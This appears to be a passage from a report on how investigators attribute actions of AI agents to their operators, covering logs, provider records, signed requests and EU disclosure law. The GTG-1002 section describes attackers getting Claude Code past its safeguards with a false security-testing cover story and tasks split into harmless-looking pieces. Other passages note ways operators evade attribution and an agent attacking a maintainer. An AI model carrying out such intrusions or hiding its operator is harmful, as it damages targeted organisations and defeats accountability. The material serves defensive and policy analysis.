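The credential an agent used, such as a password or access key, is usually the quickest lead. Whoever issued it can normally look up which person or program received it. But the credential may have been stolen from that account holder. The record also doesn't distinguish a person from an agent using their login, since the server logs the same name for both. A company can avoid this confusion by giving every agent its own credential and recording who is responsible for that agent.

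A company may learn more from its own tool logs. Many agents reach databases and other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. If the company runs the server that passes on these calls, it can record each call, its inputs and the session it came from. An entry for the backup agent at two in the morning would be strong evidence that the agent made the copy. If there were no entry, the company could rule the agent out only if it had no other way to reach the database.

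Network traffic can help identify the machine an agent ran on if that machine was on the company's network. An agent that uses a hosted model contacts the provider at nearly every step. Encryption hides the content, but the company can often see which machine contacted which provider, and when. If Priya's laptop connected to a provider more often when there were more database queries, and less often when there were fewer, that would suggest the agent ran there. If it ran elsewhere, the company sees only an outside address, often that of a rented server. The hosting firm knows who paid for the server, but will usually want a legal request before it tells anyone.

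The provider may have the prompts, which the victim's logs don't contain. It can also connect the session to an account, and the account to an email address, a payment method and the IP addresses used to log in. An investigator has to work out which provider to ask, then supply something to search for, such as the exact text and time of an unusual command. It is best to ask early, before the provider deletes old logs.

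Account and payment records can lead to the wrong person too. The operator may have paid with a stolen card, bought access through a reseller or hijacked someone else's account. In the intrusion Cruz and colleagues described, the attackers' agents took over the victim's own AI services, so the account records for that part of the attack would lead to the victim.

### GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case built on a provider's logs. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned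 the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

The group had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and handed them to several Claude sessions. Each task on its own looked like routine technical work. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A person chose the target, and Claude mapped its network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

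Anthropic could see much that the victims could not, including the cover story, the simultaneous attacks on several organisations and the points at which a person stepped in. It could also see that Claude sometimes mistakenly reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, whereas a victim's server would at most have recorded a failed login.

Anthropic concluded from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It is unclear what this is a percentage of, because Anthropic refers to "tactical operations" in one place and people's share of "total effort" in another. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would make the person's share of the time between about 1 and 14 per cent. These figures also seem to leave out building the framework.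 CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part and said that people did it. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI, and agreed that it was not fully automatic.

Anthropic also argues that the attack's pace, several operations a second at its peak, proves that Claude was working autonomously. The pace shows that nobody was typing each request, but it can't show on its own how many of the decisions were Claude's, because the group's framework tracked the attack and controlled when it moved from one phase to the next.

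Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Usage logs added some circumstantial evidence, as the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence of nationality, since anyone can keep them, but better evidence that the campaign depended on people being at work, since an agent running on its own would not need to stop at weekends.

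Outsiders could check very little of this. SC Media pointed out soon afterwards that Anthropic had not explained how it made the attribution, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, files and other traces that would let defenders search their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with technology firms and research labs.

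Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's output was. Indicators of compromise would not have shown any of this. Prompts and a log of the approvals might have, but Anthropic published neither.

Even a provider sees only part of an operation. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, and thinks the group may have passed its access to other teams after the break-ins. It also writes that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", but one company's logs can't support that claim.

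### When there is no provider to ask

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use Claude, a large American company's model, when they could have built their own system. She suspected they wanted to be seen. They may have found Claude better at the job, but she is right that a private model would have been much harder to trace.

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own machines. The prompts and answers then never reach a provider, so no company is monitoring them for misuse and there is no provider account to look up or ban. The developer or a download site may have records of which IP addresses downloaded the model, but thousands of people may have downloaded it, and others can copy it from them.

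Investigators then have to rely on the credential, the network address and whatever the agent left on the victim's systems. If the operator rented the hardware, the cloud company will have payment records and may be able to preserve the machine's disk. If the operator owns the hardware, the prompts may still be on it, but investigators can read them only if they seize the computer or find that its owner left it exposed.

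An operator can also split the work among several commercial providers. The person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, did this, and the public learned their side only because they chose to post it. Provider logs therefore give a skewed picture of who misuses agents, since they reveal only people who used a hosted model and did something the provider noticed. No one knows how many others there are.

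### Records made in advance

Some tools create a record while the agent is working, so that nobody has to reconstruct events later. The main kinds differ in what they cover and who vouches for them:

| Record | What it covers | Who makes it | What it shows if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-level provenance | The lines an agent wrote, and often the session | The agent or code editor, usually without a signature | A tool reported writing these lines |
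| Signed commit | The files, message, names and link to earlier history | Whoever holds the signing key, or a hosting site for them | Someone or something with access to the key approved exactly this commit |
| Signed web request | At least the website's domain and the address of the public key | Usually the company that provides the agent or its browser | A holder of the published key signed a request to this website |

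Git AI, an open-source add-on for Git, tracks AI authorship line by line. The agent notifies it before and after each edit, and it attributes the lines that changed in between to that agent's session. When the developer makes a commit, Git AI attaches a list of these lines to it as a note. In the memory-leak example, the note could show which function the developer rewrote and which lines came from Claude Code, whereas a co-author line applies to the whole commit.

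A developer can edit or delete the note, or never install the tool. Git also doesn't download notes by default when someone copies a project, so a maintainer may not see them. Code that someone pastes from a chatbot in another window may look as if they typed it themselves. Neither RedMonk nor the World of Code census counted these notes, so their surveys don't show how common the notes are.

A signed commit is much harder to alter, because changing a single character breaks the signature. But if the developer's key is available on their computer, an agent running there may be able to sign with it. Few people sign all their commits, and most projects accept unsigned work. If a project requires signatures, an operator who doesn't want to be identified can open a new account and create a key for it.

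### Signed web requests

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. This is a September 2026 draft from a working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, so the details may change.

The check has three steps:

1. The agent adds three headers to its request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and a web address where the signer publishes its public keys.
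2. The website fetches the keys from that address, unless it already has them, and checks the signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the website treats the address as the agent's identifier, which it can allow, block or count in its logs.

A program can claim any browser name, but it can't produce a new valid signature for someone else's address without the private key. The signature must cover the website's domain, but it need not cover the page or the content of the request. If it covers only the domain, someone who obtains a copy could reuse it for a different request to the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signers can also prevent much of this reuse by making the signature cover more of the request.

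Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could then track that person. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a "signed agent" as generally one that a user directs, while the platform running the browser signs the requests. An investigator who has a request signed this way knows which company to ask, and the company's account records may lead to the user.

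Of the 30 deployed agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. The survey concludes that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI, but its evidence is that 21 of the 30 had no documented practice, and some of those may disclose without documenting it. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented the signing protocol by October 2025. Signing still appeared uncommon a year later, since Arkose Labs found that nearly all the legitimate agent sessions it observed had no verified identity.

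An operator who doesn't want to sign can leave the headers out. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is automated. An operator can also sign under one address, abandon it after a complaint and set up another. The protocol is not designed to stop this, because its purpose is to let websites recognise honest agents.

### Proposed identifiers for agents

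Several proposals would connect an agent to the person it works for. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests headers in which an agent declares what it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. One header would contain a delegation token, which is data that links the agent to its user's existing login without revealing the user's identity to the website. If something went wrong, whoever issued the token might be able to identify the user. The European Commission has suggested using the EU's digital identity wallets, and similar wallets proposed for businesses, to hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. That could give an investigator a responsible person or company to contact, but only for agents whose operators had registered them.

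None of these identifiers proves that an AI is present. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, just as a bot can use a person's password. It argues that websites meant for agents need a separate check that a model is taking part. Such a check would still not tell an investigator whose model it was.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has generally required agents that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a last-minute amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, many of them to December 2027, but left nearly all of Article 50 in place. The exception was a duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which providers of systems already on the market did not have to comply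 with until 2 December 2026.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) says that agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. If every agent complied, people would know who the operator is. But a provider could dispute this additional requirement, because it isn't in Article 50 itself and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

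How the rule applies to software depends on who submits the work. The European Commission says coding agents and social media bots must disclose themselves if they can interact directly with people. An agent that opens a pull request and argues with the maintainers seems to be covered. The rule doesn't apply when a developer reviews an agent's patch and submits it personally, because the maintainers are dealing with a person. An agent that posts through a developer's account while the developer hardly looks falls between these cases. The Commission says the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose, but a maintainer can't see how much review took place.

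Much of the activity that investigators examine falls outside these rules. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that source code needs no machine-readable mark, so the law won't make AI-written code easier to detect. An agent that only exchanges data with a website's software doesn't have to announce itself either. If an agent interacts with a person, the disclosure must be noticeable to people, so a signed web request would not be enough. The rules also exempt systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so an undeclared agent could be a lawful undercover one.

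People who use agents professionally have a separate duty to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone proper human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Purely personal use is exempt, so someone who runs a political account as a hobby may have no duty to label its posts, though the agent's provider must still build in disclosure.

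Fines for breaking the disclosure rule can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives established providers a good reason to comply, but authorities can't fine an operator they haven't identified. The rule also covers open-source agents, although the European Commission exempts free and open-source components, such as models and tools, that aren't complete AI systems. If someone builds a private agent from such components and tells it to pose as a person, regulators may have no established company to pursue.
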